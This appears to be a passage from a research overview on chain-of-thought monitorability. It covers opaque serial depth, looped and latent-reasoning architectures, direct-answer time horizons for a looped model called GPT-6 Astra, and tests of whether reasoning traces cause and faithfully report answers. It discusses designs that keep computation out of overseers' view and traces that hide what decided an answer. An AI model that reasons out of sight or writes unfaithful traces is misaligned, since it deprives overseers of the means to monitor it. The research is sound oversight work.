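Counting layers gives only a crude measure of depth, because designers don't agree on what counts as a layer and some layers do much more than others. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count elementary operations instead. They treat the network as a circuit whose gates work on numbers instead of bits. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a simple function to one. The depth of a network f is then

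depth(f) = the smallest value, over all circuits that compute f, of the longest path from input to output

These circuits may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Without that limit, a huge table listing the right output for every input would count as a circuit, and no network could be deeper than its input is long.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation steps between points where people can read the model's output. People can read every token an ordinary transformer produces, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass and barely changes when the model writes a longer trace.

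Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. The hidden units then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
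| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total depth is 9. All the multiplications in a layer happen at once, so they count as one operation. Adding four products takes two rounds, because the circuit adds them in pairs. If each hidden layer had 1,024 units, the network would be 256 times as wide, but the sums would take ten rounds and the total depth would be 25, less than three times as much.

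The same procedure gives upper bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. T is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Bound | Bound at the longest text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. The length of the text hardly affects the bound. For the 27B model, going from about a thousand tokens to 131,000 raises it by 140 operations.

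Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that does the count in seconds, though its counts are about 28% too high on these models. It gave a depth of 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B and 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the network's parts. The mixture-of-experts model has 91 billion parameters but only 28 layers.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, allows a different set of gates and gives a rule of thumb for standard transformers:

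depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ length + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. Take a standard transformer with 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers, reading a million tokens. The formula gives 61 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,429. Doubling the width of the vectors would add 4 operations per layer, or less than 5%, while doubling the number of layers would double the total. By this count, which isn't comparable with the Gemma figures, no open model that reasons in written text exceeds 17,000.

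### What an upper bound leaves open

A bound of 11,662 operations doesn't mean that a model can take 11,662 steps of reasoning, because recalling a single fact may use hundreds of operations. In the 61-layer example, more than half of the operations in each layer come from the vector-width term, which mostly reflects long sums.

The figures are also only upper bounds on a network's true depth, which is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give one circuit for each network, and a shallower one may exist, but finding the shallowest is probably intractable. A network with a lower bound could therefore have the greater true depth. Even the true depth would only limit what the weights could do, and training may not find weights that use it.

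If the upper bound on how much serial computation a model can do between tokens is low, any sufficiently long serial computation has to pass through the text. If the bound is high, researchers have to test the model on problems to learn what it does between tokens, because the bound only gives a maximum.

The depth also depends on which points in the computation people can read, and "readable" has no formal definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether a person can answer questions about the reasoning from a point alone, or whether training shaped that point to resemble human text. Redwood Research uses a permissive version of the second criterion, in which tokens still count as readable if the trace becomes garbled during ordinary training, because their meanings started out in human text. This lets a company work out the depth before it trains a model, but a model with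 a low depth can still have a trace that nobody can follow.

### Loops and latent thoughts

Other architectures have more ways to pass a result along without writing it in the text. In the table below, L is the number of layers, D the width of the vectors, T the length of the text in tokens and S the number of latent steps. The last column leaves out constant factors and assumes L = 60, D = 8,192, T = 131,072 and S = 1,000.

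| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | L × (log T + log D) | 1,800 |
| Transformer that runs all its layers four times | 4 × L × (log T + log D) | 7,200 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 1.7 million |
| Continuous latent thoughts | S × L × (log T + log D) | 1.8 million |

A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so a chain of computation that isn't written down can run the length of the text. Some recurrent designs, such as Mamba and DeltaNets, usually process one token at a time but count as only moderately deeper than a transformer, because depth is defined by the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, and a parallel circuit can compute theirs in fewer sequential steps.

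A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. This lets an intermediate result return to the start of the loop as a vector, without being written as a token. Running 60 layers twice gives the depth of a 120-layer network with half as many weights. The model can also write a reasoning trace.

For the cup problem, one loop can do more than one written token. Each loop could carry out a whole round of merging, so a thousand shuffles would take about ten loops, while a trace with one arrangement per line takes a thousand lines. Theorems from Svete's group on padded transformers support this, but they require the number of loops to grow with the problem. A trace can get longer as the problem grows, but a model that always loops twice is still a circuit of fixed depth, so the limits of TC0 apply to it.

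*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) traces looped models from the Universal Transformer of 2018 to recent open models such as ByteDance's Ouro and Nanbeige4.2-3B. Studies have found that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026). These savings are a good reason to build looped models, but they don't show that the models need fewer written steps.

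Continuous latent thoughts can carry far more information from one pass to the next than tokens can. In Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2024, the model feeds the vector from its last layer straight back into the first layer as its next input, without choosing a token. This gives the model another full pass, as a token would. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 7,168 16-bit numbers has room for about 115,000 bits.

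In mathematics, models that reason in latent steps don't yet do as well as models that write out the same number of steps, which suggests that written steps supply more than depth. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a method in which a small extra block generates the intermediate thoughts. The method beat other latent methods, including Coconut and the gradual removal of written steps developed by Deng's group. It also ran faster than written reasoning, but on multi-hop questions and GSM8K it only approached the accuracy of written steps.

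The latent method did better than written steps on state-tracking problems longer than those in training. In problems of this kind, such as the cup problem, one rule repeats, and the model needs little besides serial depth. Word problems also require the model to choose the right operations, and training data matter for that choice. Human text contains many written steps to imitate but no latent vectors. The learning account would predict roughly this split. But latent methods have had much less investment than written reasoning, so their deficit may shrink.

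### Direct answers measured in human time

Depth describes the network. To describe what a model can do without writing, researchers borrowed a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The no-CoT time horizon is the human working time of tasks that a model solves half the time by direct answer. A common way to find it is to fit a curve such as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

to the results, where t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

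Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (December 2025) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on easy competition math problems, and found that the horizon had been doubling every nine months. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) used a broader set of more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, puzzles, programming and other subjects. It estimated a horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5, with a doubling time of about a year.

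The human times are the least reliable part of the measurement. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5, with thinking enabled, to estimate how long the median AIME participant would take on each problem. If all the estimates are too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, but the doubling time stays the same. Errors that depend on the type of problem are more serious. For instance, a model might overestimate the time for problems that look technical but are quick for a trained person.

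The uncertainty is large in any case. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5 in *Think Fast* runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

The time a task takes a person also differs from the serial depth it requires of a model. A person may spend ten minutes reading a long file that a transformer processes in parallel, but ten seconds following a chain of facts that requires the transformer to do several lookups in sequence. The horizon measures how much human work a model can replace without writing out its reasoning, so it is only indirect evidence about the depth account.

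### GPT-6 Astra

Days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make less of its thinking visible. The technique was recurrent depth, also called looping, and Kahn reports that OpenAI used it for part of the network. Safety researchers objected, mainly because they feared other companies would copy the design and take it further.

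Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the reports were misleading. He and colleagues said that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which introduces a Chinese translation of Raschka's article, quotes a more specific statement that the computation graphs of current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. Outsiders can't calculate the actual depth from this because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture. A factor of two is also not negligible, since Redwood Research estimates that doubling the depth by looping would equal years of growth in ordinary transformers.

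*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes running the model on 37 of the *Think Fast* benchmarks. The prompt told Astra to give the final answer as its first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens.

| Direct answers, % correct | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of look-ups | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1 | 55 |
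| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Graduate-level science | 64 | 89 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| KenKen (arithmetic grids) | 3 | 15 |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. It made no mistakes on the look-up chains, which had up to ten links, but it still failed most of the grids and crosswords.

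The horizon is hard to estimate because Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, which leaves too few failures to show where the curve falls. A curve fitted to the short-answer benchmarks alone puts the horizon at 2.5 hours, with no upper limit to the interval. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Varying the number and length of the imaginary tasks gave estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

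Their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute arrived at 30 minutes using only mathematics.

The fitted curve for Astra, with a horizon of 18.7 minutes and a slope of b = 0.55, predicts about 20% success on four-hour tasks. The slope is so shallow that the horizon for 80% success is only a minute and a half. Horizons on individual benchmarks range from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions. Among the 16 benchmarks that gave a usable figure, the median was two to three minutes, no longer than GPT-5.5's overall horizon, although the median leaves out the tasks on which Astra did best.

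Astra's interval also lies inside GPT-5.5's, so the horizons alone don't prove that anything improved. The scores on the same benchmarks are much better evidence, even though Astra had a different prompt and one attempt per question instead of GPT-5.5's eight. A change of prompt is unlikely to raise a score on ARC-AGI-1 from 28% to 92%. If the horizon is 15 to 40 minutes, Astra is two to four years ahead of the yearly doubling. *Think Fast* predicted a 30-minute horizon for the end of the decade.

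Astra also writes shorter traces, as the depth account seems to predict. Raschka has a simpler explanation, according to Wallstreetcn. A better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs fewer tokens whatever its architecture. He points out that within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody attributes that to looping. Trace length is therefore poor evidence about depth, and direct answers are better evidence.

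### Questions with several hops

Older public benchmarks may have leaked into the training data. To avoid this, one outside tester wrote 24 new prompts, most of them questions that chain several facts together, and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol. The tester asked for an immediate answer in the prompts, and OpenAI's interface again reported no reasoning tokens.

The questions in one group all end with the same three steps. The model has to find the inventor a capital's international airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The questions differ in how they identify the capital.

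| How the question identifies the capital | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, in the tester's wording | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could rarely combine even two facts without writing out its reasoning. The tester judges that when some of the facts are fairly rare, Astra can manage four or five hops and Sol two or three. The tester's wording for the second row is loose, but it was the same for both models.

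Some of this success could come from statistical shortcuts. Few airports are named after inventors, so a model might guess the inventor without working out the city. Most surnames have between four and nine letters, so the answer is probably one of about six elements, and even a blind guess would sometimes be right. Sol's 30% on the shortest version may come entirely from such guesses.

Such shortcuts can't explain the whole pattern. All four versions mention an airport and an inventor, so if Astra had skipped the geography, a more roundabout description of the capital would have made little difference. Instead, its accuracy fell from 100% to 20%. (The drop from 70% to 62% could be chance, with 50 samples each.) The longer wording might also have confused the model without adding any real steps. Repeating a question 50 times shows how reliably a model answers it, but doesn't show how well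 the model would answer similar questions. With 24 prompts, the hop counts are only rough estimates.

The tests show that the time a person needs to answer a question is a poor guide to how many serial steps it requires. The tester thinks a person who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes, which is far less than Astra's estimated horizon.

The tester also suggests why looping might help more than the extra depth implies. A network may retrieve a fact in too high a layer to use it in the next lookup. Suppose a model stores facts about rivers in layers 15 to 25 but works out the river's name only at layer 40. An ordinary network can't go back to those layers without writing the name down, so it would need a second copy of the facts higher up. A looped network can pass through the same layers again, so it could manage more hops than an ordinary network of equal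 depth.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether this happens in Astra.

### Better prediction as a second source

Direct answers can also improve without any change in architecture. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next

A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that direct answers improve as perplexity falls in the base model, which is the network after its initial training on text and before any further training. They found that some architectural changes also improve them.

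draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that the two go together. The post reports a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and the ability of the finished model to answer without a trace, and calls on the other leading companies to publish the relationship for their models.

A plausible reason for the connection is that people often write down an answer without the steps that led to it. If a text tells the story of the baker's rolls and continues "so she filled 7 bags", the model can predict the "7" well only if it does the arithmetic before that token. Training on such sentences gives the model practice in answering directly. Prystawski's group showed that long jumps are rare in text compared with short ones, but even rare examples add up over trillions of tokens.

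A correlation can't show that better prediction is the cause. Developers often lower perplexity by training larger networks, which tend to have more layers and store more facts, so depth, knowledge and practice all increase together. The finding on architecture suggests that practice isn't the only source of improvement, but it doesn't show how much of Astra's gain comes from depth, knowledge or practice.

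### What is left of the depth account

These results limit the depth account without refuting it. Training can't enable a circuit of fixed depth to track the cups through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles, unless TC0 equals NC1. Astra failed on 85% of KenKen grids, which is consistent with it running out of serial steps but doesn't prove that it did.

The number of layers in a model is a poor guide to how much it has to write down. If the ability to solve problems without written reasoning doubles every year, it grew about eightfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.5 in 2026. Over that period, the depth of open models rose only slowly, and OpenAI says the depth of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A network about as deep as GPT-4 could therefore probably have done much of what models needed to write down in 2023 without writing it, but training hadn't yet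 found the weights. Deng's group saw the same thing on a small scale with GPT-2 Small and 9-digit multiplication.

A defender could answer that a modest increase in depth can produce a large gain. When neighbouring steps can be merged in pairs, as shuffles can, each extra round of merging doubles the length of series a network can handle. On such problems, doubling the depth could account for an eightfold gain or a much larger one. Recalled facts can't be merged this way, because the model has to know the city before it can look up the airport. For these, doubling the depth should at most roughly double the number of hops, which is about the size of the increase from two or three hops to four or five. The match is suggestive, but it rests on one person's impression of 24 prompts, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how deep Sol is.

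Looped models allow a cleaner test because some designs can run a variable number of loops with the same weights. An experimenter could keep the model's knowledge and training fixed, change only the number of loops, and record the longest chain of facts the model completes in a direct answer. If the chain grows with each loop, the model was limited by too little serial computation. Comparing the model with an unlooped network of the same total depth and perplexity would then show whether the benefit comes from the depth itself or from returning to the layers that hold the facts.

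## Whether the written steps cause the answer

GPT-6 Astra can directly answer many questions that earlier models could answer only with a trace. When it writes a trace for one of these questions, the steps may contribute nothing to the answer. Every account of why chain of thought helps, except the sceptical one, can be correct only if the answer depends on the steps. But the model can attend to the question as well as the trace when it produces the answer, so a correct answer after a sound trace doesn't prove that the trace led to it.

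Researchers test whether a model relies on its trace by changing the trace and seeing what happens to the answer. The table applies the usual tests to the baker's problem, where the trace goes from 60 rolls to 56 rolls to 7 bags.

| Test | What the experimenter does | What to expect if the answer relies on the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Stops the trace after "60 rolls" and asks for the answer | The model is wrong more often |
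| Error insertion | Changes 56 to 48 and lets the model continue | The model answers 6 |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the lines but keeps their content | The answer is still 7, unless the exact wording matters |
| Deletion | Removes "60 − 4 = 56 are left" and keeps the other lines | The answer changes, unless another line supplies the 56 |
| Resampling | Has the model write many new endings, some from just before a line and some from just after it | The share of correct answers differs between the two |

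### Cutting and corrupting a trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran several of these tests on a 175-billion-parameter chat model. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, usually after about four sentences of reasoning. For truncation, they cut each trace after every sentence in turn, asked for an answer, and checked whether it matched the answer after the full trace. For error insertion, they replaced one sentence with a false version written by another model, and the chat model continued from there. The last two columns below are averages over the places where they cut or edited the trace.

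| Task | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy with a trace | Answers changed by truncation | Answers changed by an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

When the researchers removed the whole reasoning trace, the model changed its answer on more than 60% of AQuA questions, but on fewer than 10% in each of three sets of school science questions. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options. It then chose 4.67%, although the right answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%.

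Reliance on the trace was not closely related to how much the trace improved accuracy. On LogiQA, truncating the trace changed a quarter of the answers, yet the trace raised accuracy by only one point. The gain in accuracy is the number of answers the trace corrects minus the number it spoils, so a large gain requires many changed answers, but a small gain can occur with many or few.

Model size mattered too. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, where Lanham and colleagues could control the difficulty, larger models again changed their answers less often, and any given model changed its answers less often on easier sums. Models seem to rely less on their written steps when they can solve the problem without them.

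One experiment tested whether the wording of the reasoning carried a hidden code. A model that couldn't see the question paraphrased the start of each trace, and the chat model then finished the trace. Accuracy hardly changed. Only the start was paraphrased because the end nearly always states the answer, which would have made the test trivial.

A paper released at the same time, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), had models split a question into subquestions and answer those first. Corrupting this reasoning changed the final answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought did.

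Error insertion can mislead in both directions. A model that notices the false line and recalculates will keep its answer, even if it would normally have used that line. And a model may change its answer because the edited line doesn't fit the text around it. *LIFT* (2025) therefore also uses truncation, which adds no foreign text. For a question q, steps r₁ to rₙ and answer a, it measures

effect of cutting at step i = log p(a | q, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

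This is the combined effect of step i and everything after it, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one step. Forcing an answer is also somewhat unnatural, because the model has to stop where it would have kept writing.

### Deleting steps

Deletion tests check which steps can be removed without changing the answer. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) define the minimal core of a trace as the smallest set of its steps that still gives the same answer. Checking every subset would take too long, so they remove one step at a time, always the one whose removal seems to do the least harm, and stop when any further deletion would change the answer.

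One test deleted reasoning steps only when the model's answer stayed the same. Over six benchmarks and four models, it removed 46% of the steps, and the shortened traces gave the original answer 86% of the time. The other 14% presumably comes from variation between runs. When half the steps had to be deleted, choosing them carefully kept 79% of the answers, compared with 47% for random deletion. About 58% of the steps were removable on easy problems and 34% on hard ones.

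A model that received another model's core gave the original answer 85% of the time, compared with 88% for the full trace and 64% for a random selection of steps of the same length. This is good evidence that the content of the steps in the core matters.

These traces had only about ten steps, so they resemble worked solutions more than the long traces of reasoning models. GPT-5, one of the four models, also does hidden reasoning. It may have found the answer there before writing the steps that the researchers deleted, and it may have reasoned again before answering from the remaining steps.

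Steps that seem to add little can still matter. Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, looked for correct steps that made little progress, such as "Ticket is $4" after the model had already worked out that the child's price was 4. They measured progress by how much a step changed a numerical summary of the text so far. They then removed the stated answer from the end of each trace and had Llama-3.1-8B work it out from the rest.

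| Change to GSM8K traces | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Delete the steps with little progress | −5.38 |
| Shorten the trace, mostly by merging such steps with their neighbours | −0.91 |
| Delete only the last step | −1.97 |
| Delete half the steps at random | −15.31 |

The 5.38 points mean that some of the "idle" steps helped, perhaps by recording what a number stood for. Merging saved 31% of the tokens with little loss in performance, so the model seems to need most of what these steps contain but not a separate line for each. However, a language model merged the steps and may have filled in some missing links itself.

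Both studies edit finished traces, which limits what they can prove about how the model reached its answer. In the baker's trace, "60 − 4 = 56 are left" can be deleted because the next line, "56 ÷ 8 = 7 bags", repeats the 56. But the model may have been able to write that next line only because the 56 was already there. Similarly, Chowdhury and Manocha point out that if two lines give the same number, deleting either one doesn't change the answer, even if the answer depends on having at least one of them.

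### Letting the model continue

Resampling avoids this problem because the model regenerates everything after the chosen point. In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace one step with an alternative, have a model write several new endings and count how many still reach the correct answer. If enough do, the researchers drop the original step. With Qwen-2.5-72B, GSM8K traces shrank from 8.1 steps to 2.3, while AIME traces shrank only from 12.5 to 12.3.

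The procedure shortens only traces that reached the right answer, which on AIME were 16.7% of the total. If the averages also include the traces that didn't, the successful AIME traces lost about 1.2 steps each, or 10%, still far less than the 72% on GSM8K. The procedure also counts a step as unnecessary if the model can reach the answer another way, so it may remove replaceable steps that the original answer depended on.

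Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, follow a trace from beginning to end in this way. They define the potential of a partial trace c for a question x as the chance of a correct answer if the model continues from there:

potential(c; x) = P(final answer is correct | x, c)

They estimate it by sampling 128 continuations and counting the correct ones. A truncation test, by contrast, demands an answer at once.

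Among traces that end correctly, the average potential (the chance of reaching the correct answer from a given point) provably never falls from one token to the next. This follows from looking only at the successes, so it isn't evidence that the steps help. Suppose the potential is 0.5 and the next line moves it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The average over all traces is still 0.5. But nine out of ten successful traces took the line that raised it to 0.9, so the average among successes is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

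On problems from the 2024 AIME that the models solved only some of the time, the potential rose steadily in just 15% to 45% of correct traces, depending on the model. Between 36% and 62% had a sudden sharp rise, and between 5% and 41% had a sharp drop. Bachmann and colleagues say that such drops are more common in reasoning models, but the figures are mixed. Drops occurred in 40% of correct traces from Llama-3.1-70B, which isn't a reasoning model, and in 18% of those from Qwen3-32B, which is.

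In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B had to find the best dimensions for a box. The trace's potential fell when the model tried a standard inequality that is valid but too weak for this problem. It rose when the model wrote that two sides must be equal, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. The last jump came from simple arithmetic that the model usually got wrong. The steps that raise potential most are therefore not always the ones a person would find hard.

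Some correct answers depended little on the trace. On one problem, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long trace whose potential stayed close to zero, then gave the correct answer, 80, and wrote that its reasoning didn't support it. In up to 20% of correct traces, the potential stayed flat until very late, a pattern that Bachmann and colleagues associate with guessing. This pattern was less common in larger models and absent in Qwen3-32B.

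Text can be useful even where the potential stays flat. If a model reliably multiplies two long numbers, writing out the multiplication won't raise the potential, because the model would have done so in nearly every continuation. But the model may still be unable to answer without writing it out.

The same caution applies to *Thought Anchors* (2025). It resampled traces sentence by sentence in two distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1, with 14 and 8 billion parameters, and measured how much the distribution of final answers changed when the model wrote something else in place of each sentence. Sentences that set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty, for example by deciding to check a result, had more influence than sentences that calculated something or recalled a fact. One reason may be that a model can choose among several plans, but if it skips a calculation, it will usually do the same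 one a line later.

Moving a trace to another model gives stronger evidence that content matters. Bachmann and colleagues had Qwen3-0.6B continue from the first part of traces written by Qwen3-32B. With as little as 20% of a trace, the small model began to solve 2025 AIME problems it had failed before. Traces from GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different developer, also helped. The small model couldn't have worked out these answers before reading the text, so the benefit must have come through the text, although some of the borrowed passages might already have contained the answer.

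### Reading results back from the text

If a model uses its trace, we should be able to see it retrieve earlier results when it needs them. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) looked for this in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using nested true-or-false formulas. For "(True or False) and (False xor True)", the model works out each bracket, writes down the two results and combines them. The main test used formulas with 31 operations. Ministral 3 8B Reasoning got 99.2% right when it wrote every result and 59% when it had to answer at once. Guessing would get 50%.

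Chun and colleagues took the network's internal vectors at matching points in 256 traces and measured how easily a flat boundary could separate those where a given bracketed expression was true from those where it was false. The two groups separated sharply just before the model wrote the expression's result, then mixed again as it went on to the next expression. When the model later needed that result to evaluate a larger expression, the groups separated again, but less sharply.

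The second separation still occurred when the researchers had the model print asterisks where it would normally have restated the values it was combining, so the model was bringing the earlier results back for the calculation itself, not just to write them again. The experiment doesn't establish that the model took them from the text, because nobody changed a written result to see whether the next one changed with it. Chun and colleagues did find that attention to an earlier result was strongly correlated with how separable that result became.

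*CRISP* (Lan, Dai and Li, 2026) used both attention and deletion to study which reasoning steps affect the answer. In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the final answer attended mainly to the marker that ends the reasoning, and that marker attended to a few of the steps. Deleting the steps that received the most attention from the marker made the model much less certain of its final answer. Deleting those that received the least had little effect, and deleting random steps had an intermediate effect.

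However, the written steps aren't the only route to the answer. A survey by Pan and colleagues describes work by Dutta and colleagues (2024), who found that Llama-2 used two routes toward an answer at once, one directly from the question and one through the written steps, and that these merged in the later layers. The survey also describes circuits that correctly track the current state of a problem even when some written steps are noisy or missing.

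It is hard to measure how much a model relies on its written steps when it can also get the answer directly from the question. If it can reach 7 bags either way, damaging the steps leaves the answer unchanged, and the test detects no reliance even though the model may have used the steps whenever they were intact. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model didn't need those particular words, but it is weaker evidence that the model ignored them.

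### Answers that can be decoded early

Another approach is to find out when the answer becomes available inside the network. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of predicting a model's final choice from the first part of its trace. A probe, a small classifier, uses the network's internal activations. A forced answer makes the model choose immediately. A monitor, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, uses only the text to identify which option, if any, the model has settled on.

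They applied these to R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measure the contrast by the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement, so a value near zero means the two improve at about the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two figures were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

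The monitor scores low at the start partly because it may decline to answer until the text indicates a choice. Forced answers are better evidence about whether the written steps cause the answer. If the model already gives its final answer when stopped early, the remaining steps rarely change it. Boppana and colleagues also stopped the models as soon as the probe was confident, which saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

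Model size had the same effect as in the 2023 experiments. On MMLU, the probe could predict the final answer of the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, almost from the beginning of the trace. For a distilled version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half.

A probe may be able to decode an answer before the model has settled on it. On an easy question, the probe may detect a tentative answer that the model usually keeps but occasionally abandons, and the later steps could cause those occasional changes. Boppana and colleagues found some support for this, since backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost exclusively in traces where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. These phrases therefore tend to accompany real changes inside the model, although the results were inconsistent on whether the two happen at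 the same point in the trace.

### Where reliance is well shown

The evidence is strongest for long calculations that a model can't do in one pass. When He and colleagues erased the trace in their experiments with shuffled objects, accuracy fell to chance. With nested formulas, the 40-point gap between written and direct answers means that the trace must have changed at least 40% of the answers. The same reasoning applies to the large gains that Kurtulush measured on GSM8K and MATH. Such a gap proves only that the model needed to write something, but filler adds too little to explain it. In competition mathematics, the transfer of partial traces between models is also evidence that the content of the trace matters.

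On graduate-level science questions, the case that the written steps cause the answer is good for R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS. The case is poor for school science and much of MMLU, where capable models often have the answer before they write any steps. Little of this evidence comes from the strongest current models, because their developers hide the reasoning traces and outsiders can't freely edit or resample them.

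Models should rely less on written steps for a given task as they improve. Astra answers 77% of one set of competition problems correctly without writing any steps, so it can need them for at most the other 23%. When it does write steps for problems in the 77%, it may still take its answer from them. To find out, an experiment would have to prevent the model from computing the answer directly from the question.

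## Whether the written steps report what the model computed

A model can rely on its trace even when the trace leaves out what decided the answer. Suppose a user gives a model the baker's problem and adds, "I'm fairly sure it's 8 bags." The model writes that 5 × 12 = 60 and 60 ÷ 8 = 7.5, rounds up and answers 8. It used those lines, since changing their numbers would have changed the answer. But without the user's remark, it would have subtracted the four burnt rolls. Someone who reads only the trace sees a careless mistake and can't tell what caused it.

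### Three standards of faithfulness

Researchers use at least three standards to judge whether a trace is faithful. The weakest requires that the trace say nothing false about how the model reached its answer. Another requires that it leave out nothing important. The strictest requires that each written step correspond to something the network did, and that the steps depend on each other in the same way as the network's operations.

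| What the model did | What it wrote | Nothing false | Nothing important left out | Matches the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out each line from the one before | Three correct lines of arithmetic, then 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| Skipped the burnt rolls because of the user's remark | 60 ÷ 8 = 7.5, rounded up to 8 | yes | no | partly |
| Had 7 before it wrote anything and ignored its own lines | Three correct lines of arithmetic, then 7 | yes | no | no |
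| Guessed | "I checked this on a calculator and got 7" | no | no | no |

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) combine these standards, requiring that every step matter to the answer, that the answer depend on the steps, and that the text disclose all the critical causes. They also list sound reasoning as a criterion, but concede that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning faithfully. They accept text that works as a simplified causal model of the computation, even if it doesn't record every internal operation.

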